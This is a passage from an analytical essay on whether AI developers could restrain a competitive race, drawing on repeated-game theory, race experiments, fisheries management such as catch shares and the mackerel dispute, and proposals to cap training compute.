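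Greater patience doesn't help in this example because the prize outgrows the income from restraint. Suppose instead that the resource is always worth 1 and that sustainable use gives each player 1 a round. With a *δ* of 0.9, holding back for ever is worth 10 and liquidating alone is worth 5, so patient players can sustain restraint. For AI developers, much depends on whether cautious development can earn enough to compete with the prospect of winning outright. Adding disasters to the Maas game would also make liquidation less attractive.

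The threat of punishment can fail even if a breach is not certain to win the race. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma with a *δ* of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and a breach followed by punishment is worth 14. If winning the race for good is worth 100 today, a breach pays once it brings an 18 per cent chance of winning. This is a more serious problem than a race that might end at any time, because the developer that cheats is the most likely to escape punishment.

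### Refundable deposits

Salizzoni and colleagues propose a way to restore cooperation when players know which round is the last. After each round, every player can choose to pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary, who returns all the money at the end. The first player to break the restraint, or to skip a deposit, gets nothing back. Players who expect the others to cooperate find it worthwhile to pay.

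In a three-round game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a *δ* of 0.8, backward induction leads both players to race throughout if there are no deposits. Refundable deposits can give them a reason to hold back, as future rounds do in an endless game. If each player deposits 1 after the first round and 1.5 after the second, a player who holds back in the last round gets 3 plus a refund of 2.5, while one who races gets 5 and loses the deposits. At the start of the second round, going along with the scheme is worth 5.9 and breaking it is worth 5.8. At the start of the first, the figures are 6.7 and 6.4.

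The stake must at least equal the gain from cheating in the last round, which is *T* − *R*, or 2 in this example. Salizzoni and colleagues found that two or three rounds were enough for most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas they examined, when each deposit was limited to what the player had earned in that round. Deposits didn't help players who were too impatient to cooperate in an endless game.

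The intermediary does not need the power to compel anyone, but it must see what the players do, keep their deposits safe and follow the refund rule. With AI developers, it would therefore need reliable information about how fast each one was progressing. The bigger difficulty is that if cheating could win a company the whole race, its deposit would have to be worth about as much to it as that chance of winning, and few companies could afford to lock up so much money. Deposits seem better suited to limited agreements, such as a six-month delay to a product, where cheating would bring only an ordinary commercial gain.

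### What AI rivals could do to a defector

The most obvious punishment is to race in return. The threat is believable when racing leaves the punisher better off than letting a rival race alone, as in the last section's example, where disaster meant a loss of 60. But if joining in would raise the chance of disaster, a developer that would lose much more than that would do better to stay out. The developers most worried about disaster may therefore make the least believable threats, and a rival that had less to lose, or worried less, could race without fear of retaliation.

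Racing in return also endangers everyone else. Salizzoni and colleagues consider a similar problem in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. If everyone stops contributing after one player free rides (enjoys the others' contributions without making any), the punishment hurts them all. If some keep contributing, the free rider still benefits, so a larger deposit is needed to deter free riding.

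Developers could punish a defector more selectively by withdrawing other forms of cooperation, such as sharing security information or working together on common standards. This adds little danger, but the penalty is small compared with the prize for winning. Withholding safety research would be a harsher punishment, but it would be self-defeating because it would make the fastest developer's models more dangerous.

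Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. Sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The proposal addresses the problem in the Maas game, because the punishment would come before anyone had won. The main objection is that a state would have to recognise a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a war. AI projects are hard to observe from outside, and a false alarm could lead a state to attack a country that had done nothing wrong.

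Role-play offers some evidence of how such threats might turn out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. Races often divided the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. The losers were willing to carry out the punishment, but the prospect of it had not stopped the race. Players who agreed to slow down found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Cooperation usually required top-down intervention, such as nationalisation or a partnership between government and companies.

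On the other hand, teams often reached the most powerful form of AI in the game at the same time, so the race did not always have a single winner. All these findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the sessions, and the game was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The findings help show how an agreement might fail, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is to fail.

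### How people behave in a repeated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people's behaviour more systematically, using participants recruited online, with 338 in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. They also earned the following amounts each round, with the participant's own payoff listed first.

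| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant plays safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Participant plays unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and if the two were level they shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

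In a single round, both players do better if both play unsafe, because they get 2 each instead of 1. The risk of a setback is the only reason for restraint. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, which is half the prize plus 1 for each of nine rounds. Two who are always unsafe would get 68 each (half the prize plus 2 a round) if they avoided a setback, so they can expect 68(1 − *p*), where *p* is the maximum risk. Joint restraint is therefore better for both when 59 is more than 68(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 13.2 per cent. The other totals are calculated in the same way.

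| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, both players do better if both race, so there is no tragedy to avert. At 60 and 90 per cent, players face a stag hunt if each must be either always safe or always unsafe. But players can also be unsafe in only some rounds. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who is unsafe once against a rival who is always safe wins by half a step, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99. Restraint is also vulnerable to this kind of limited cheating in Polborn's model.

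Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, although two players who were always unsafe at 90 per cent could expect a payoff of only 6.8 each. In the 10 per cent group, which was added later, people played unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

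Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their rival. After a rival played unsafe, a participant's odds of playing unsafe in the next round roughly doubled. This looks like the retaliation on which trigger strategies rely, but it could also arise because some pairs were more inclined to race than others. The statistical model that the researchers had planned in advance allows for such differences. In that model, the odds rose by only about a third for people who had just played safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

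The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the main analysis. Among people whose own last move was unsafe, the relationship disappeared or reversed. These patterns came from a search after the predictions had failed, so they need confirmation in a new experiment.

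A real AI race also differs from the experiment in who bears the danger. In the experiment, only a winner could suffer a setback, so a participant could avoid one by staying half a step behind. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the best of the four strategies in the paper's theoretical model relies on this by starting safe and then copying the rival. In a real race, a disaster could harm everybody, including whoever came second. This might make people more cautious, because they would suffer from a rival's recklessness, or less cautious, because holding back would no longer keep them safe.

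The tendency to copy a rival at least fits a larger body of research. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 survey by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette of experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. By their account, the most common strategies include reciprocal ones such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Others always cooperate or always defect. In those experiments too, people's attitudes to risk usually predicted their strategy poorly. An agreement that relies on reciprocity therefore has some basis in how people behave, but its members can't assume that everyone will reciprocate.

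In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race, with two to five players. They checked whether each model understood the game before interpreting its choices. A model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving it the correct arithmetic or changing the labels for its answers could change its later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. Models that played unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to their rivals, and adding more players had no consistent effect.

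Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. The results are a reason to distrust simulations that use language models as stand-ins for company leaders, since a change of wording can alter the outcome even when the incentives are the same.

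## How fisheries limit a shared catch, and when they fail

In most of the repeated games discussed so far, the payoffs in each round are the same whatever happened in the round before. Fishing is different, because a country that catches more this year leaves fewer fish to breed for everyone next year. If a country holds back, there will be more fish later, but its rivals can catch them.

### The great fish war

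Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that fish the same stock. Each season they catch some of the fish, and the rest breed. If they leave an amount *L*, next season's stock is *L* to the power *a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. In these units, an unfished stock settles at 1. If *a* is 0.5, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5, while one of 0.81 grows only to 0.9, so a small stock grows faster in proportion. Each country values its catch by the logarithm, so going from 1 tonne to 2 is worth as much to it as going from 10 to 20. Each country also values the next season less than the current one, by a discount factor *b*.

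*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018), a machine learning paper that uses the fish war as an example, gives the solution for any number of countries, *n*. In equilibrium, the fraction of the stock that they leave in the water is

*ab*/(*ab* + *n*(1 − *ab*)).

The results below are for *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.95, so *ab* is 0.475. The catches are long-run values, after the stock has settled.

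| Countries | Fraction left in the water | Total catch per season | Catch per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.214 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.130 | 0.026 |

Five countries together catch only about half as much as a single owner would, because so few fish remain to breed. If they took the single owner's catch and split it equally, each would get 0.050, nearly twice what each gets in equilibrium.

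Countries overfish a shared stock because a country that leaves fish in the water gives up that whole catch but shares the offspring with its rivals. The fraction of the stock left is *ab*, here 0.475, times the fraction that a country's rivals don't take. A single owner has no rivals, so it leaves 0.475. With two countries, the rival takes 34 per cent, so the fraction left is 0.475 × 0.66, or 0.31. With five, a country's rivals together take 68 per cent, and the fraction left falls to 0.15.

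The countries in this model overfish even though they can see exactly how many fish there are and value next season's catch almost as much as this season's. If they valued both equally, with a *b* of 1, two countries would still leave only 0.33 of the stock, and five only 0.17.

The countries have no way to punish each other. As Levhari and Mirman explain, each responds to the size of the stock and ignores how the other has behaved. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) added the threat of retaliation, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out when such threats could support the best joint outcome. Suppose the countries take the catch a single owner would, split it equally, and return to overfishing permanently if anyone takes too much. If *a* is 0.5 and the countries detect a breach after one season, this threat works for two countries when *b*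 is at least about 0.55, and for five when it is at least about 0.6. Most governments are probably patient enough. Cave also asked whether countries would carry out their threats if they could renegotiate after a breach, since the victims may prefer a new agreement to years of overfishing.

Competition does more damage in some models than in others. Hartwick (1980), in *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, modelled a fishery where the cost of fishing depends on how many fish there are, and where boats can enter and leave. He found several possible equilibria and concluded that competition does not always lead to more boats and fewer fish than cooperation. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, found that when polluters share a lake, the result of competition can be close to that of cooperation. In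 *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026), a shared resource shrinks as greedy users multiply but doesn't always run out, though that model includes one responsible population that helps to restore it.

### What lasting commons have in common

Ostrom's communities could do things that the countries in the fish war can't, such as meet, make rules and appoint guards. The eight design principles that she drew from the lasting cases are, in plain words:

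1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people get out is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of the people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. A small or first offence brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring larger ones.
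6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, local groups belong to larger organisations, and each level deals with the problems it can handle.

Rules about who may use a resource often also set when they may use it. For example, a village might let families take turns at the best fishing spot. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested how easily such customs arise in a simulated fishery with up to 64 computer agents. Each agent learned only from its own past catches and could not communicate. The agents did not have to agree on a rule, but they needed a signal they could all see, so the researchers showed them the same repeating series of numbers, which had nothing to do with fish. The agents learned to time their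 fishing by it, and their combined earnings rose by 258 per cent on average.

The principles about monitoring and penalties work together. Li and colleagues show that cheating leaves someone worse off on average if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain. If a herder gains 1 by overgrazing and his neighbours catch him half the time, the fine must exceed 2. If they catch him nine times out of ten, a fine of 1.2 is enough. A community that watches closely can therefore keep its penalties mild, so it does less harm when it punishes someone by mistake.

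Larger fines don't always reduce rule-breaking. Li and colleagues describe a game by Franz Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer can steal water and the next farmer downstream can keep watch. Suppose watching lowers the downstream farmer's payoff by 1, a watcher spots a theft 80 per cent of the time, and catching a thief raises the watcher's payoff by 5. Watching is then worthwhile only if theft happens at least a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 0.8 × 5 = 1. If theft were rarer, the downstream farmer would stop watching and theft would increase again. A larger fine doesn't change this calculation, so in equilibrium it leads to less watching and the same amount of theft. To reduce theft, the community has to make watching less burdensome or more rewarding.

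In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás analysed 91 studies and found that the evidence supported the eight principles well. They proposed splitting three of the principles in two, which makes eleven. For example, they separated monitoring users from monitoring the resource, since a community may be good at one and bad at the other.

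The review is better evidence that the principles accompany success than that they cause it. A community with a healthy fishery can more easily afford guards and may have less to argue about. Researchers may also be more likely to study communities known for managing their resources. Most cases involve local people sharing a forest, a pasture, an irrigation system or inshore waters, so it's unclear how far the principles apply to large companies or states.

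### The race to fish, and how catch shares ended it

Industrial fisheries usually start with a catch limit, a cap on the total that all boats may take in a season. The limit can protect the fish if it is low enough and the authorities enforce it. But it doesn't divide the catch among the boats, so each crew tries to catch as much as it can before the fleet reaches the limit.

Pacific halibut became the best-known example of what can happen when a fishery limits the total catch without dividing it among boats. In Alaska, the season lasted more than 150 days in the early 1970s. As more and faster boats joined, the authorities had to close it earlier, and by the early 1990s it lasted two or three days a year in most areas. Crews went out in dangerous weather because they could not afford to miss an opening. They abandoned gear, and so much halibut arrived at once that processors had to freeze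 most of it. A cap on AI companies' total computing power could set off a similar scramble if it did not set each company's share.

In 1990, the halibut season in British Columbia lasted six days. The next year, Canada gave each licensed halibut boat there a share of the catch, and Alaska did the same in 1995. A catch share is a fixed portion of the catch limit that belongs to one user. A boat with 1 per cent of a 10,000-tonne limit may catch 100 tonnes, and it can do so whenever the weather and prices are good. The halibut seasons soon lasted about eight months. Owners of catch shares also benefit if the stock grows, because a rise in the limit to 12,000 tonnes would let the same boat catch 120 tonnes.

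Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham tested whether catch shares protect fish in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008). They compiled data from 1950 to 2003 on 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below a tenth of its highest recorded level. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970, about 9 per cent would have been collapsed in 2003, instead of more than a quarter.

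Catch shares may look more effective than they are because governments introduced them where fisheries were already in better shape, or where they had good scientists and honest inspectors. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing fisheries in similar ecosystems and for related species, but they could not measure everything that makes a fishery well run. Catch is also an imperfect measure of fish numbers, since it can fall because managers have lowered the limit. Cindy Chu looked at the stocks themselves in *Thirty Years Later* (2009) and found more mixed results. Of 20 stocks under catch shares, 12 improved afterwards and 8 continued to decline.

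The evidence that catch shares slow the race is stronger. Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith, in *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (2017), studied 39 fisheries in the United States that had adopted them. They matched each with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how the length of the two seasons changed after the adoption. For example, if one fishery's season grew from two months to five while its partner's grew from two to three, they would credit catch shares with two of the three extra months. They found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened seasons, both when they analysed all the fisheries together and when they combined separate estimates for each pair.

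This design removes any influence that affects both fisheries in a pair, such as a rise in fuel prices. Managers may have chosen fisheries where the race was about to slow down anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain the result across so many fisheries. So catch shares probably stop people racing, while their effect on the fish depends more on whether the total limit is right.

The other main objection is about who receives the shares. Governments have usually given them away in proportion to past catches, which rewards the boats that fished hardest and leaves out crew members and latecomers. People who expect this have a reason to catch more before the shares are fixed. Two Icelandic fishermen who fished without a quota took their case to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. In 2007 the committee found that the system discriminated against them, because it had turned the catches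 of the early 1980s into lasting privileges for the boat owners of that time. Owners can also stop fishing and lease their quota to others, who do the work for a small part of the proceeds.

Auctions or periodic reallocation could make catch shares fairer, but the people who already fish would have less reason to support them. This may be why governments so often win their support by giving them free shares. In all these fisheries, a government decided the allocation, kept outsiders away and punished boats that exceeded their quotas. Catch shares therefore show that dividing up a limit can end a race when someone can enforce the division. They are much weaker evidence that rivals could do it without an enforcer.

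### Newfoundland cod

An enforcer isn't enough if it misjudges the size of the stock. Before Newfoundland's northern cod collapsed, Canada had taken control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, driven most foreign boats off the fishing grounds and set yearly catch limits that were cautious on paper. Cai and colleagues cite the cod as a typical example of overfishing under open access, but that description doesn't fit those years.

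Government scientists greatly overestimated the number of cod. They relied partly on how much the offshore trawlers caught per hour, which normally falls as fish become scarce. But cod crowd together when their numbers drop, and the trawlers were also getting better at finding them, so hourly catches stayed high while the stock shrank. With an overestimate like this, even a sensible rule can lead to overfishing. If managers want boats to take 20 per cent of the fish but believe there are twice as many as there are, the boats will take 40 per cent.

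Inshore fishers noticed the decline sooner, because they set their traps close to shore and depended on the cod coming to them. They complained during the 1980s that catches were falling, but officials gave more weight to the offshore figures. When scientists lowered their estimates at the end of the decade, ministers cut the catch limit by less than the scientists advised because they feared job losses.

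Canada closed its northern cod fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work. The government expected the closure to last two years but did not lift it until 2024, when it set a limit of 18,000 tonnes. Boats had caught about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Fishers can usually tell from falling catches that a stock is shrinking, but the collapse of northern cod shows that better technology can hide this decline from the people whose figures are used to set catch limits.

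### North-east Atlantic mackerel

The main problem with mackerel has been dividing the catch. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland all have mackerel in their waters. They meet every year and receive the same advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body. In *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14* (2023), ICES advised a total catch of no more than 739,386 tonnes in 2024. Its 2024 advice lowered this to 576,958 tonnes for 2025, and its 2025 advice lowered it to 174,357 tonnes for 2026. *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025), from the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, reported that the spawning stock had by then fallen below the lowest of ICES's safety limits and that the parties had no agreed long-term strategy.

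Since 2010, catches have averaged 39 per cent above the level ICES advised because the parties set their own quotas, FiskerForum reported in *ICES advises brutal pelagic TAC cuts* (2025).

| Year of fishing | ICES advice (tonnes) | Agreed total (tonnes) | Agreed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 | 576,958, by all six parties | None |
| 2026 | 174,357 | 299,010, by four of the six | 79.45% among the four |
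| 2027 | 352,938 | 352,938, by all six parties | None |

The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that the six parties accepted the scientists' exact figure for 2025. But they did not agree on how to divide it, so each set its own quota. Blue Marine Foundation, in *mackerel fishing should be cut by 70 to prevent stock collapse*, cited scientists' estimate that boats would catch 755,143 tonnes that year, 31 per cent more than the agreed total. This can happen even if each party keeps to what it considers its fair share. If six parties agree to catch 100 tonnes in total and each claims slightly more than the others think it deserves, their quotas might add up to 130 tonnes.

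In December 2025, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on shares for 2026. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* set the total catch at 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above what ICES had advised. The Scottish Government's copy lists 30.55 per cent for the UK, 26.40 for Norway, 12.00 for the Faroes and 10.50 for Iceland. Those shares come to about 237,600 tonnes, so the four parties gave themselves more than ICES had advised for everyone.

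The Faroese government defended the total as consistent with ICES's principles, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. It could probably say this because ICES recommends a higher rate of fishing for a healthy stock than for a depleted one, and the four used the higher rate. They shared the same scientific advice but still chose the part of it that suited them.

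The EU and Greenland were not part of the deal. Europêche, which represents the EU fishing industry, complained that the deal rewarded countries for having set themselves excessive quotas in earlier years (Baird Maritime, *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*). If that is right, a country that overfishes gains a stronger claim in the next round of talks as well as the extra fish. The EU had set a provisional limit based on 90 per cent of the ICES figure. It chaired further talks on shares in March 2026, but they ended without progress (The Brussels Times, *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*).

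Russia, which fishes for mackerel in international waters, set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026. That was 22.6 per cent of the four parties' total, more than the 20.55 per cent they had left for the EU, Greenland and Russia combined. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), to which all these parties belong, responded by capping Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), other members may not refuel boats that carry Russian mackerel caught above the cap or take their fish aboard at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland can also turn such boats away from their ports, and the EU had already done so that summer.

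These sanctions show that states can punish overfishing by withholding something the other side needs, without a higher authority and without overfishing in return. Russia was an easy target because several members were already on bad terms with it, but coastal states have also punished each other this way. In August 2013 the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control and restricted Faroese boats' use of its ports, because the Faroes were overfishing a shared herring stock. It lifted the measures a year later. Europêche has called for trade measures over mackerel as well.

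The outlook improved in September 2026, when ICES advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027 (Local.fo, *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*). Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reported that this was 102 per cent more than the previous advice because the spawning stock was back above the precautionary limit. Such a large change within a year probably reflects revised estimates as well as new fish, and governments that doubt the scientists can cite it.

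NewsIreland.EU, in *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026), described the recommendation for the same year as an 11 per cent cut. Both descriptions can be true if the cut is measured against the catch expected in 2026. That catch would then be about 397,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised.

All six parties met in London from 20 to 22 October 2026 and accepted the new figure, but they again failed to agree on shares and promised to resume talks at the first opportunity (Fishnews, *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*). In November, NEAFC adopted the same total by majority vote and allowed Russia 1,765 tonnes, with penalties for exceeding it. Russia voted against (Fishnews, *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*). At the start of that meeting, the head of the Russian delegation had blamed persistent overfishing on the unsettled shares (Fishnews,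 *НЕАФК обсудит стратегии на 2027 год*). The Faroes granted Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel for 2027 in exchange for fishing rights in the Barents Sea (Local.fo, *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027*).

Blue whiting and herring in the same waters have similar problems. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, says that catches of the three stocks exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes in a decade. Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* reported that all these fisheries have lost their certification. A group of 58 companies that want sustainable fishing has urged the governments to agree on how to divide the catch. Climate change makes agreement harder because it moves fish between countries' waters, so any division based on past catches soon looks unfair to at least one country.

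In the fish war calculation, a threat to return to overfishing was enough to hold five fairly patient countries to a sustainable catch, assuming they had already agreed to equal shares. The mackerel states have no agreed division, so they can't tell a breach from a disagreement about what is fair, and nobody knows what a country would have to do to end the punishment. AI developers could face the same difficulty. If they all agreed to slow down, they would still have to decide whether the leader could keep its lead, and a company that was behind might want to catch up first.

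### How AI developers compare with Ostrom's communities

AI developers are in a worse position than the mackerel states, which at least share a scientific adviser and meet every year to discuss a common catch limit. The developers do not fully satisfy any of Ostrom's eight principles.

| Principle | Do AI developers meet it in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly. The leading companies are easy to name, but newcomers can join them and nobody has agreed who would have to hold back. |
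| Rules that suit local conditions | No. The companies have no common limit on the pace of development. |
| A say in the rules | Partly. Companies write their own safety policies, but most people who would bear the risk have no say in them. |
| Monitoring | Partly. Outsiders test some models, but they depend heavily on the companies for access and information. |
| Graduated penalties | No. A company that speeds up pays no agreed penalty to anyone. |
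| Cheap ways to settle disputes | No. Rivals have no common body that could decide whether one of them had gone too fast. |
| The right to organise | Doubtful. US law gives fishing cooperatives some protection from competition law, but AI companies have no similar exemption. |
| Layers of organisation | Barely. Company policies and national laws exist side by side, with no shared rule on pace to connect them. |

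## Limits on computing power

AI developers have not agreed on any limit to their pace, but they all need computing power, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as one of the most promising places to check on what they are doing. Computing power can run short by accident, or governments can cap it deliberately. Unlike a cap, a shortage gives each developer a reason to acquire what it can before its rivals do.

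### Whether a shortage slows the race

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued until 2030, the largest models could use about 3,000 times as much as today's. But the computing power that a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The cost of the largest training run therefore has to rise nearly fourfold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion now, the largest in three years would cost about $57 billion. Developers will eventually run short of money, if not chips, memory or electricity first.

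Money is still plentiful. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to raise capital spending by 77 per cent from the year before. A Carnegie Endowment paper on data centres cites an April 2026 forecast that big technology companies would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. But 77 per cent more spending buys about 2.3 times as much computing power as the year before. Training runs can keep growing fivefold a year for a while by taking a larger share of the total, but not indefinitely.

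A chip shortage can slow every developer and still intensify competition, because a chip is worth more to a developer when getting it also deprives a rival. Suppose two developers have 50,000 chips each. If chips are plentiful and one developer buys 10,000 more, it leads by 10,000. If the supply is fixed, it has to take those chips from its rival, so it leads by 20,000.

Safety research needs the same chips as training. A company with plenty of chips can test one model for dangerous behaviour while it trains the next, but a company with few has to delay training to run the tests. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that fewer resources could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the market.

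China has faced a shortage of advanced chips because of US export controls. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the analyst Kendra Schaefer says the controls are pushing China towards policies for getting more out of the computing power it has. Better methods would make up for some of the missing chips, and China would keep those methods if the shortage ended.

### How a cap would work

Anyone designing a deliberate cap on computing power would have to decide what to count, how high to set the cap, how to divide the allowance, and what to do about cheating.

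The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do 989 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. A thousand H100s running at half that speed would take about 23 days to do 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

Developers would look for ways to lower the count, such as training a large model and using its output to teach a small one. The 2025 version of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) closes this loophole by counting the training of both models. But it doesn't count trial models that people examine and discard, so a developer could use many times the ceiling in computing power on experiments.

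The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. Its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods from an approved list. Developers could train existing models with at most another 10²³ FLOP.

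These limits would prohibit training some models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much compute to train as the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP allows. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need four years to reach the ceiling.

Every party would have the same ceiling for each run, so they wouldn't have to agree on how to divide a total, which the mackerel states have failed to do. They would still have to settle who gains and who loses, since the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty. The coalition would presume that anyone who broke the limits was trying to build superintelligence, and could impose sanctions and,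 if those failed, disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

Aguirre's ceiling for training is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. He would also limit anyone running a finished model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed.

Other proposals would cap total computing power and let developers trade permits, much as boat owners trade catch shares. In the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), Joel Christoph suggests that developers with better safeguards should need fewer permits for the same amount of computing power. Suppose a permit costs $1 million and normally covers one unit. A developer with poor safeguards might need 150 permits for a run of 100 units. If it improved its safeguards enough to need only 80 permits, it would save $70 million.

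This would give companies a commercial reason to be careful, but it would also let total computing use rise above the cap. If a regulator issued 1,000 permits and every developer qualified for half the normal requirement, developers could use 2,000 units in total. To hold the cap, the regulator would have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved, just when developers expected a reward for improving them.

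*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China to cap the production of AI chips and robots. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, governments sell permits "to the highest bidder" and pay the proceeds to citizens (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*). Growiec and colleagues think companies would find it harder to evade permits they must buy before building anything than a tax on what they have built.

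Computing power also accumulates during an agreement. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if a deal collapsed, developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without it. If compute doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in just over three years and a hundredfold in under seven. Unlike a pause in fishing, which lets fish stocks recover, a pause in training leaves developers with more chips if the race resumes. Kokotajlo therefore wants any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down.

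Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, objects that the plan's cap on computing power would give a few officials control over research and let the state profit from a scarcity it had created. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that anyone could check the regulators' work because the evidence behind their decisions would be public. But publishing the evidence wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a government that pays its citizens from permit sales has a reason to sell more permits.

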